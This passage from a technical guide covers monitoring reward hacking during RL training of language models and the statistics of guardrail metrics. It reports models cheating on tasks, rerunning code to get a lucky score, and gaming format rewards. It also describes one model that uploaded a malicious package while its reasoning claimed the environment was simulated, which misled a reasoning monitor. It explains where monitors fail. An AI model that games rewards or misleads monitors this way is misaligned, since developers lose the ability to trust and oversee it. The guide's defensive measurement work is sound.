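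The grader also misses cheating when every attempt at a task passes, because it examines only groups with both passes and failures, and Xiaomi's sampler discards groups in which every attempt passed. If all 16 attempts at a task copied the same leaked answer, they would neither reach the grader nor train the model, and the developers would need the separate audits to discover the leak.

### What the monitor can see

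Most monitors read the text of the task, the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. The reasoning can reveal an intention to cheat, but it can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic describes a cybersecurity exercise in which a configuration error gave its model Claude Mythos 5 internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents Anthropic had examined but would have missed this one, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at risk.

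This was reckless behaviour in a test, not reward hacking in training, but the same weakness could affect a monitor for either. Anthropic also gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. A developer could similarly run one monitor on the full transcript and another on the actions and results alone.

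A monitor that can act has better evidence. Xiaomi's grader can open the project's code and run its own tests, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, and about $330,000 of that (12.7%) went to grading, although much of the grading compared the quality of honest solutions.

Activation-based monitors instead use the numbers inside the model as it processes each token. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families:

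1. They fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of gaming an evaluation.
2. They recorded activations from the last four layers while both versions answered the same prompts.
3. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few features out of about 8,000.
4. They trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the two versions apart.
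5. They averaged its estimates over all the tokens and layers, and flagged a response if the average was at least 0.5.

They then tested the monitor on versions whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, none of which the classifier had seen. The measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

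The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on these mixed versions and from 0.78 to 0.96 on the versions trained only on hacking examples, so the monitor works beyond the two extremes it learned from. But Wilhelm and colleagues treated GPT-4o's judgement of the written answers as correct, so a high score shows agreement with a text-based judge and is not evidence that activations catch hacks such a judge would miss. The classifier also learned to recognise which version produced a token, which is not quite the same as recognising a hack.

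A monitor's high F1 score may not carry over to a training run with few hacks. If half of the responses are hacks, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90% and an F1 score of 0.90. If only 1% are hacks, the same monitor's precision falls to 8% and its F1 score to 0.15. Developers need the sensitivity and specificity separately to estimate the true rate of hacks from the share of responses flagged.

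The signal was also strongest at different points, early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that stopped halfway could work for one model and fail for the other. A monitor that reads activations can flag a response before it is complete and does not depend on what the model writes. Running both kinds of monitor would let human readers start with the rollouts that only one of them flagged.

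### Planted loopholes and impossible tasks

Measuring sensitivity requires a set of known hacks, and a healthy run produces few. Developers can collect more by planting a loophole, such as an answer file in a folder the agent can read, and logging whether the agent uses it. They can then use the log to label each rollout without anyone judging it.

ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, changes the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the tasks' written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a hack. Suppose an agent passes 120 of 400 such tasks and the monitor flags 90 of the passes. The monitor's sensitivity to these hacks is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 83%. To measure specificity, the developer also needs honest rollouts, such as those where the agent can't access the tests and its solution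 passes a separate hidden check.

Xiaomi applied a similar idea to the scorer for its office tasks. It created solutions that looked correct but didn't complete the task, to test whether the scorer would reject them. It also added checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases.

After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its tests of new models. In its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time. In a simulated replication of that incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

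A model that recognises a planted test may behave differently on ordinary tasks, and an impossible task encourages cheating because the model can't succeed honestly. These tests are therefore better for checking the monitor than for estimating a run's hack rate. Developers should keep the planted rollouts out of the model's training and mix them with ordinary ones so that human readers don't know which are which. Each type of hack needs its own planted cases, because a monitor that is good at detecting rewritten tests may still miss copied solutions.

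### Transcript reviews at the large laboratories

Anthropic reports on its transcript reviews in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. Models summarised the transcripts, then summarised the summaries, until the result was short enough for people to read. This covers far more transcripts than people could read themselves, but a hack left out of the first summary because it seemed unimportant will be missing from the later ones.

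Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's guide to the system card for the later Claude Fable 5, reports figures from coding environments with a high risk of hacking. About 24% of training episodes involved hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. The difference matters for a monitor because a model can recognise that it is being graded and still do the work honestly. The figures cover only these high-risk environments, so neither is the hack rate for the whole run.

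Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August 2026 the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed closed until people could review them. A web company would treat a guardrail alarm in much the same way, except that Anthropic could pause individual environments instead of a whole product change.

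A monitor can only flag the transcripts it receives. When Anthropic first searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set, which contained a fourth incident, while collecting material for an outside investigation.

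Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these, found the four known incidents again and found no others as severe. This is encouraging but weak evidence of the search's sensitivity. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

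METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, models cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. Xiaomi's figure of less than 2% is the share of hacks among all rollouts, so the two figures are not comparable. For example, if half of the runs METR studied had succeeded, 16% of successes would be 8% of all runs.

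In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The report includes tests of Anthropic's monitoring and a section on monitoring during training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later examined the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

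The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review gives a reason to doubt published evidence about monitors, but it does not provide a sensitivity figure that a developer could use in the correction.

### Hacks that nobody has named

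A monitor that looks for known hacks will report a low rate when the model invents a new one. *Reward Hacking* describes several hacks that Anthropic had not seen in earlier models. In one, Mythos Preview apparently measured the same code repeatedly to get a lucky result. Its notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". A monitor for tampering would not have flagged this, because no test or scoring file had changed.

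Open-ended reading can find such cases. The reader asks how the agent earned its reward and whether the person who set the task would accept that, instead of asking whether the agent edited the tests. Anthropic had people check every evaluation attempt that received the maximum score. This finds hacks efficiently because successful cheating tends to produce high scores. But the checked attempts are not a random sample, so the share of cheating among them can't serve as the hack rate. The method also misses hacks that earn only part of the reward.

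Readers also need to know what good work looks like. Xiaomi asked for audits from the point of view of the people who would maintain the code. When it trained models without its grading agent, these audits found more and more code that hid errors, relaxed checks or changed settings just for the evaluation. Each change might pass as a clumsy repair on its own. None requires a leaked answer, so Xiaomi's count of confirmed hacks could have stayed at zero while these changes spread.

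Another approach is to group similar rollouts by their commands, the files they changed, their length and their score, and then read a few from each group. Suppose a new hack appears in 25 of 25,000 rollouts. Reading 500 at random gives a 39% chance of seeing it. If software sorts the rollouts into 100 groups and 20 of the 25 with the hack fall into one group of 40, reading five from every group, also 500 in total, gives about a 98% chance.

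That advantage disappears if the hack does not look unusual. A rollout that downloads a newer release may stand out by its commands, but one that hides an error may look like the hundreds that actually fix one. Many unusual rollouts are also harmless, such as those where a tool crashed or the agent found a clever solution. A hack that has become common will form a large, ordinary-looking group, so developers should look at groups that are growing quickly as well as small ones.

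Once readers find a new hack, the team can write a detector for it and run it on stored rollouts from earlier in the run. The hack rate may then rise for checkpoints that had seemed clean. The team should recompute the whole history with the new definition and keep the old series beside it. Otherwise, an increase caused by better detection would look like the model cheating more often.

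## Breaking an average into its parts

A run's overall hack rate, like its mean reward, is an average over environments, prompts and rollouts whose results may be moving in different directions. Either average can stay flat while one environment gets worse, and mean reward can rise without the model improving at anything. Web companies have the same problem with averages over users and pages. Their analysts split the metric into parts, which usually helps but can also mislead.

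### Numerators and denominators

Many metrics divide one count by another. For example, the click-through rate of part of a web page is the number of clicks on it divided by the number of times users saw it. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's MSN homepage, which consists of modules with links on different topics. The team moved one module from near the bottom of the page to higher up, and its click-through rate fell by 40%.

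Clicks on the module had risen by 74%, but displays had risen by 200% because people no longer had to scroll so far to reach it. The module's click-through rate therefore fell by 42% (1.74 / 3.00 = 0.58). The reported 40% differs slightly because Microsoft averages each user's own rate. The test was a success, since the click-through rate of the whole page stayed flat and revenue rose because the module made more money than the ones that lost clicks to it.

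The two ways of computing a rate can differ much more than this. If one user clicks on 1 of 2 displays and another on 5 of 50, the average of their rates is 30%, but total clicks divided by total displays is 11.5%. Microsoft prefers the average of rates, which tends to be more sensitive and keeps very active users from dominating. An RL team can compute a pass rate for each prompt and average over prompts, so prompts with many surviving rollouts don't count for more.

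In RL, the model can learn to change the denominator of an average. Cursor's Composer, for example, avoided risky edits by asking questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and Jackson and colleagues explain that it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so some decline in editing would have been welcome. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a change the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the falling rate through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

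Invented figures show why the quality of the edits would not have revealed the problem:

surviving edits per request = share of requests with an edit × share of edits that survive

Suppose the model edits code in 80% of requests and 75% of those edits survive in the user's project, which gives 60 surviving edits per 100 requests. If it later edits code in only 50% of requests and 84% of those edits survive, the survival rate rises, but the number of surviving edits falls to 42 per 100 requests. Jackson and colleagues also mention models that split code into artificially small functions to game a measure of complexity. If that measure is an average per function, adding small functions lowers it without making the program simpler.

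### Uneven effects across segments

A change can also help one group and harm another. Bing tested a new way of auctioning and placing ads, meant to raise revenue while keeping the number of ads about the same. The test looked very successful, as revenue rose by 2.3% and ads per page fell by 0.6%.

Dmitriev and colleagues then separated original pages, which appear when a user types a query, from duplicate pages, which reload when the user clicks a result and presses the back button. Ads per page had risen by 0.3% on original pages and fallen by 2.3% on duplicates. If the mix of pages stayed the same, the duplicates must have carried about 35% of the ads:

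0.65 × 0.3% − 0.35 × 2.3% ≈ −0.6%.

Microsoft considered the original pages more important and decided the test had missed its goal. The overall figure was correct, but it weighted pages by their number of ads rather than their importance. The same can happen in an RL run, where an environment may supply many rollouts just because its tasks are short.

Microsoft often finds that a change affects user segments unevenly, such as a feature that fails in one version of one browser. Its software searches every experiment for these effects because there are too many metrics and segments for people to check. RL can also have very uneven effects across tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training an NVIDIA language model with RL on 21 environments covering mathematics, code, safety, chat and other areas. Training on all of them together gave stable gains, but training on a single environment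 caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. A chart of performance on only the training environments would not show these regressions, but a guardrail on unrelated tasks could.

### When both segments improve and the total does not

Splitting a metric can also make it seem to have improved when it has not. In another Bing test, analysts evaluating a new ranking algorithm separated users who had seen a deeplink (an extra link to a section of a website) from those who had not. Sessions per user rose significantly in each group, but not across all users combined.

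The algorithm had changed who saw deeplinks. Some users who would have seen one no longer did. They were less active than the average user in the group they left, so that group's average rose. They were more active than the average user in the group they joined, so its average rose too. In this invented version, 20 users with 7 sessions each change groups:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
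| Saw a deeplink | 100 users, 10.0 sessions each | 80 users, 10.75 sessions each |
| Saw no deeplink | 100 users, 4.0 sessions each | 120 users, 4.5 sessions each |
| All users | 200 users, 7.0 sessions each | 200 users, 7.0 sessions each |

Nobody's behaviour changed. This is Simpson's paradox, and here the total is right and the segments are misleading.

In other cases the total is misleading. *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox* (Armstrong and Wattenberg, 2014) gives the example of US wages. Between 2000 and 2013 the median weekly wage rose by 0.9% after inflation, yet it fell by between 1.2% and 7.9% in each of four education groups. Over the same period, the number of workers with at least a bachelor's degree grew by 33%, while the number without a high school diploma shrank by 21%. Armstrong and Wattenberg consider milder cases more dangerous in some ways. If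 wages fell by 1% overall and by 0.5% in every group, few people would look further, because the total and the groups would all show a fall.

### Separating real change from mix shift

A developer can calculate how much of a change in mean reward comes from the mix. The mean is the sum of each environment's weight, its share of the rollouts, times its average reward. Suppose an environment's weight goes from w₁ to w₂ and its reward from r₁ to r₂. Its contribution to the mean then changes by

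w₂r₂ − w₁r₁ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(r₂ − r₁) + ½(r₁ + r₂)(w₂ − w₁).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms in w₁r₂ and w₂r₁ cancel. Adding up all the environments gives

change in mean reward = Σ average weight × change in reward + Σ average reward × change in weight.

The first sum is the change within environments, and the second is the mix shift. The method comes from a 1955 paper by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, use it to separate differences in life expectancy from differences in education.

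Suppose a run has two environments, and the easier one, A, grows from 50% to 70% of the rollouts:

| | Weight | Reward | Change within | Mix shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.60 × −0.02 = −0.012 | 0.79 × 0.20 = +0.158 |
| B | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.40 × −0.02 = −0.008 | 0.39 × −0.20 = −0.078 |
| Whole run | | 0.60 → 0.66 | −0.02 | +0.08 |

The mean reward rises by 0.06 although the model gets worse in both environments. If the environments had stayed weighted 50/50, the mean would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.58.

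Using the average of the old and new weights is a convention. If A's reward had risen to 0.90 and B's had stayed at 0.40, the change within environments would be 0.05 with the old weights, 0.07 with the new weights and 0.06 with their average. The average counts both checkpoints equally, and the parts add up to the total change with no remainder.

Riffe and colleagues warn that the total mix shift is meaningful but each group's share of it is not. Adding 1 to every reward in the table would change nothing about the run, but it would change the two mix terms to +0.358 and −0.278. Their sum would still be +0.08. A dashboard should therefore show one figure for the total mix shift and a separate figure for the change within each environment.

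### What shifts the mix during a run

Filters often change the mix of data behind an average. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on training a model for Indian languages, notes that dynamic sampling, which drops prompts whose attempts all pass or all fail, can make the proportions in training differ from the listed ones. Suppose two environments supply equal numbers of prompts, with 16 attempts at each prompt. If every prompt in the first has a 50% pass rate and every prompt in the second has a 98% pass rate, the filter keeps almost all prompts from the first but only 28% from the second. The first environment then makes up 78% of the training data.

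Xiaomi's Sample Mixer prevents this by holding each source's share steady, but the prompts within a source can still become easier or harder. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a filter that keeps problems the current model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The model's failure rate on these problems stayed near 50% throughout training. When the researchers tested fixed checkpoints from before and after training on the same batches, both did worse on the later ones, so the model had improved even though its failure rate stayed flat.

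Training can also make the problems easier. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), several methods give the model part of a teacher's guidance and adjust the amount as it learns. More guidance raises the expected reward, so the training curve partly reflects how much help the model received. A fixed set of problems without guidance allowed a fair comparison, and all four methods reached broadly similar rewards on it by step 1,200.

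Scoring checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts removes the mix shift, but Armstrong and Wattenberg point out that an analyst should sometimes find out why the mix is changing instead of adjusting for it. If B shrinks from 50% to 30% of the rollouts because its servers keep crashing, adjusting for the shift will correct the average but won't fix the servers.

### Reward components

Many runs add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and others for format or brevity. If the weights stay fixed, the change in the total is the weighted sum of the changes in the components, with no mix term.

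Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with equal weights for correctness, format and length. In one run, the total changed sharply between steps 35 and 40:

| | Step 35 | Step 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.258 | 0.090 | −0.168 |
| Format and length together | 1.187 | 1.883 | +0.696 |
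| Total reward | 1.445 | 1.973 | +0.528 |

After training with these weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score across accuracy, format and length rose from 46.0 to 75.4, but its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. The model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. Adding rewards doesn't always lower accuracy. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started at only 8.5%, improved to 15.9% under the same scheme.

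Training on a sum of rewards can go wrong even when none of the individual rewards is faulty. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that, in a simplified model of GRPO, a sum that treats two rewards alike favours the one that is easier to obtain. Suppose correctness and brevity are each worth 1 point. A full solution that is right 90% of the time but too long for the brevity reward earns 0.9 on average, while a bare guess that is always short and never right earns 1.0. In one of their experiments, a model trained only on correctness solved a problem in 205 tokens, while a model also rewarded for brevity gave a wrong answer in 8.

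Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Giving credit for brevity only when the answer was correct worked much better. With Qwen3-4B, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts was 58.1% under this rule and 22.0% under the plain sum of the rewards.

Plotting each component would expose these failures, but the averages don't show how the components combine. If half of all answers are correct and half are short, the correct answers could all be short or all be long. Yuan and colleagues therefore tracked combinations, and saw "wrong, well formatted, short" quickly become the most common one.

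A component's average is also a poor guide to its current effect on learning. A format reward that every rollout earns can raise the total by one point without changing any advantage in GRPO. Developers should also look at how much each component varies within groups.

### How much of the gain is length

A reward model can favour long answers even when length is not a separate component. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in early RLHF. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO, then the standard RL algorithm for this purpose, on three sets of preference data. They then split the gain in reward as follows:

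1. They sorted the answers from before and after RL into buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. They computed the gain in average reward within each bucket.
3. They averaged these gains, weighting each bucket by its number of answers from both models.
4. They divided the result by the overall gain.

When there are equal numbers of answers from both models, step 3 is the "change within" term of the mix-shift formula, with length buckets in place of environments.

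| Data | Average tokens before → after | Gain in reward | Share of gain within buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came as answers got longer. Stack answers couldn't grow as much because they were already near the length limit.

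Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than length-only training did, but these won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, so length-only training had evidently changed other qualities of the answers too.

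The 2% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT buckets contained many answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, the share within buckets was 15.1%.

These results come from small models and the reward models of 2023. Later work found that the problem persisted, but that models can improve substantially without writing longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO increased the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that took length into account raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so longer answers can't explain that gain.

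Penalising length does not always remove its influence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews experiments with methods that learn directly from preferences. Length penalties shortened the answers, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the model's implied reward in 11 of 12 settings. Length can also bias evaluations. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), adjusting the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval for length raised its agreement with the LMSYS Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

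Some growth in length has nothing to do with the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces part of it to GRPO's original formula, which divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000. The model can therefore drift towards longer wrong answers.

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL failures, Verma (2026) blames a different formula, which averages over all the tokens in a batch and so gives long correct answers more influence. One of the book's remedies is to average within each response first, which restores the division by response length that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises. Plotting length separately for correct and wrong answers would help a developer tell which problem a run has, although harder prompts can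 lengthen both kinds of answer.

### A dashboard that leads to transcripts

A useful dashboard lets a developer trace a change in the average to the rollouts that produced it. The design below is an inference from these cases.

1. **The whole run.** The top level shows the held-out goal and the guardrails on a fixed set of prompts. Beside them it shows the mean training reward, with its change split into change within environments and mix shift.
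2. **Environments.** Each environment has its own reward, hack rate, number of rollouts started and share of the training data. The dashboard sorts environments by how much they contributed to the change.
3. **Components.** For the chosen environment, the developer sees each reward component, the common combinations, the numerator and denominator of every ratio, and the length of correct and wrong answers.
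4. **Transcripts.** Each figure links to a random sample of the rollouts behind it, with attempts at the same prompts by an earlier checkpoint for comparison.

*GlyphBench* (2026), which trains one model on 100 games, covers the first two levels. It weights all 100 tasks equally in its overall score and plots a training curve for each. These curves show each task's reward but not its share. Armstrong and Wattenberg's comet chart shows both by drawing each segment as a streak from its old size and value to its new ones, coloured by whether the segment grew or shrank. In the example with two environments, the streaks for both environments would slope downwards while the streak for the average sloped upwards.

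Suppose the developer in that example opens environment B, where the reward fell from 0.40 to 0.38. Its reward is 0.8 times the share of rollouts that pass the tests plus 0.2 times the share with correct formatting. The pass rate fell from 30% to 25%, which lowered the reward by 0.04, but correct formatting rose from 80% to 90% and offset half of that drop. The developer then reads rollouts that are correctly formatted but fail the tests, and might find that the agent now writes a neat summary without running the tests.

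Reading transcripts is necessary because the same figures can have different causes. Verma describes runs in which the format reward reached 1.0 while accuracy stayed at 0. Either the model had learned the format without any content, which calls for a new reward, or the program that extracted the answers expected a different notation, which calls for repairing the scorer.

### Segments that the model itself changes

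The deeplink test went wrong because the treatment affected who belonged to each segment. Both deeplink segments failed the sample ratio test. When a segment fails, its results are invalid, and the results of the other segments in the same split are often invalid too.

In RL, training can change almost any property of a rollout, including its length, whether it used a tool and whether it finished, so comparing average rewards within groups defined by these properties can mislead. If a coding agent starts asking questions instead of making edits on hard tasks, its average reward on rollouts with edits will rise even though no edit has improved. Singhal and colleagues' length buckets have the same weakness. A question that got a 60-token answer before training may get a 150-token answer afterward, so the buckets compare answers to different questions. The paper's percentages describe how the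 reward gain was distributed and don't prove that length caused it.

It is safer to segment by facts fixed before the rollout begins, such as the environment, the language or the source of the prompt. To study length, a developer could group prompts by the length of the starting model's answers and keep those groups for the whole run.

Groups based on difficulty need more care. If the starting model solves a prompt half the time, it has about a 6% chance of failing four attempts in a row. If the developer labels that prompt "unsolved" and tests it again, its pass rate will appear to jump from 0% to 50% without any training. The developer can avoid this by using one set of rollouts to form the groups and another to measure the starting pass rate.

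Behaviour that the model changes is still worth measuring as an outcome. Cursor found its problem by plotting the share of edits, rather than by comparing sessions with and without edits.

### Chance finds among many segments

The more segments a developer checks, the more differences will appear by chance. With 20 independent segments and a 5% significance threshold, there will be one false positive on average, and the chance of at least one is 64%. A dashboard that shows four components for each of 25 environments makes 100 comparisons, which would produce about five false positives.

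Dmitriev and colleagues warn against repeatedly dividing users until some group shows the hoped-for gain, a practice that also makes Simpson's paradox more likely. An RL team whose overall score is flat will be tempted to do the same. Stricter thresholds, which the next section covers, reduce false positives. Choosing the segments before the run also helps. If an environment shows a surprising difference, developers can test both checkpoints on fresh prompts from it. The new data will also give a better estimate of the effect's size, because the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates it.

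Small segments produce the noisiest results. *GlyphBench* uses 200 held-out examples in each test of its model, or about two per task, which is enough for an overall score but too few to judge a single task. Even 1,000 rollouts per checkpoint may be too few. In environment A, where the reward fell from 0.80 to 0.78, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points if each rollout earned 0 or 1 and came from a different prompt. The 2-point fall could therefore easily be chance. A developer would need about 6,500 rollouts from each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size at the usual 95% confidence level.

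## Setting limits and combining many metrics

A test may find no significant decline in a guardrail metric because it was too small to detect a real one. To rely on a guardrail, a team has to decide how large a decline it will accept, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

In one test on Microsoft's MSN site, page views per user rose by 0.5%. A change of that size matters to a mature business, but the result was not statistically significant. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that the team could not conclude that page views had stayed the same, because the confidence interval covered about ±5% and the test had 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real change) only for changes of 7.8% or larger. The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so detecting 0.5% would have taken (7.8 / 0.5)² ≈ 243 times as many users.

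When a small test does find a significant effect, the estimate probably overstates the true effect, because only an unusually large estimate reaches significance in a small test. Dmitriev and colleagues advise teams to calculate sample sizes beforehand, at least for the OEC and the guardrails, and to aim for at least 80% power. For US tests of features that affect most Bing users, the standard advice is to include at least 10% of users for one week.

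### Three tests for one metric

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, which sets out Spotify's method, distinguishes three tests. Each tries to establish a different claim. At a one-sided 5% level, with higher values being better, they work as follows:

| Test | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The metric improved | estimate − 1.645 × standard error > 0 |
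| Non-inferiority | The metric did not worsen by as much as the margin | estimate − 1.645 × standard error > −margin |
| Deterioration | The metric worsened | estimate + 1.645 × standard error < 0 |

Suppose a success rate falls by 0.5 percentage points and the margin is 2 points. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the true change could plausibly be as bad as −3.5 points, so the metric fails the non-inferiority test. The deterioration test does not detect a decline, so a team that ran only that test might wrongly call the change safe. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the worst plausible change is −1.5 points and the metric passes the non-inferiority test. With a standard error of 0.2 points, the metric passes that test and the deterioration test detects a decline, and both results are correct because the metric has worsened by less than the margin.

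### Spotify's decision rule

Spotify combines these tests into one rule. It recommends shipping a change only if:

1. at least one success metric is significantly better,
2. every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior,
3. no success, guardrail or other monitored metric has significantly deteriorated, and
4. no data quality test, such as the sample ratio test, has failed.

The third condition partly protects against margins that are too generous. But with enough data, any real decline in a guardrail, however small, fails the condition, which makes the margin almost irrelevant. An RL team with large samples might prefer to investigate a small decline rather than automatically reject the checkpoint.

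Success metrics need a stricter significance level because any one of them can justify shipping. If a change does nothing and a team tests five independent success metrics at 5%, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Spotify divides the 5% by the number of success metrics, so with five metrics it tests each one at 1%.

Guardrails don't need this correction. If one guardrail has truly worsened by its full margin, it has a 5% chance of passing, and adding more guardrails can only make the change less likely to ship.

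A harmless change must pass every guardrail, which is difficult when there are many. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* gives the example of independent guardrails with 80% power each. Ten of them would all pass only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. Spotify therefore divides the acceptable chance of missing a good change by the number of guardrails plus one. The extra one accounts for the success metrics as a group. With a 20% chance and ten guardrails, each test needs a power of 1 − 0.20 / 11 = 98.2%. The power must be slightly higher still because false alarms from the deterioration and quality tests can also block a good change.

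In Spotify's simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the full rule approved a truly good change 26% of the time without any corrections and 86% of the time with them. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, it did so 62% of the time without corrections and 95% with them, so the corrections can require more data than a team needs.

A missed regression has two names, which can cause confusion. On its product site, Spotify calls it a false negative and describes it as the main risk for a guardrail. In a non-inferiority test, it is a false positive, because the team has wrongly concluded that the metric is safe. The significance level of that test limits the risk of this error, and its power is the chance of clearing a harmless change.

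Dividing the significance level also works for a dashboard that compares many environments. With 100 comparisons, testing each at the 0.05% level limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. Each comparison then needs about 2.4 times as many rollouts to keep 80% power. More elaborate corrections can need less data, but Spotify avoids them because they complicate confidence intervals and sample size calculations.

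### Airbnb's guardrails and the single score

Airbnb uses guardrails to start a discussion between teams. One team's change can improve its own metrics while harming another team's, and a change that fails a guardrail goes to the affected teams for review. InfoQ's *Airbnb* describes three guardrails, based on an account by Airbnb's Tatiana Xifara:

- **Impact:** the measured decline must not exceed a threshold *t*.
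- **Power:** the standard error must be below a set fraction of *t*, such as 0.8*t*.
- **Significance:** for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant decline triggers a review, however small.

This is a looser standard than Spotify's. If a change truly lowers a metric by *t*, the impact guardrail misses it half the time, while a non-inferiority test with a margin of *t* would pass it 5% of the time. At the maximum standard error of 0.8*t*, a harmless change has an 11% chance of triggering the impact guardrail. A non-inferiority test with 80% power would need a standard error of about 0.4*t*, which requires about four times as many users.

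Airbnb can accept a looser standard because people review the flagged changes. According to InfoQ, the system flags about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stops about five of them. An RL team could use a similar threshold to decide when to read rollouts, but that threshold would be too weak as the only condition for releasing a model.

A single weighted OEC avoids most of these calculations, since there is only one test, and it makes the trade-offs explicit. Suppose a team scores a coding agent by its clean success rate minus twice its hack rate. A checkpoint that raises clean success by 5 points and hacking by 2 points scores 1 point higher on this OEC, even though it would fail a guardrail that allows hacking to rise by at most 1 point.

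The weights are hard to choose. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* notes that a good OEC takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and that experimenters may struggle to interpret a complicated one. A large company may also be too diverse for one score. Guardrails, however, can reject an excellent checkpoint that misses one limit by a fraction of a point. A reasonable compromise for RL is to use guardrails to reject unacceptable checkpoints and a weighted score to rank the rest.

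### How many prompts a guardrail needs

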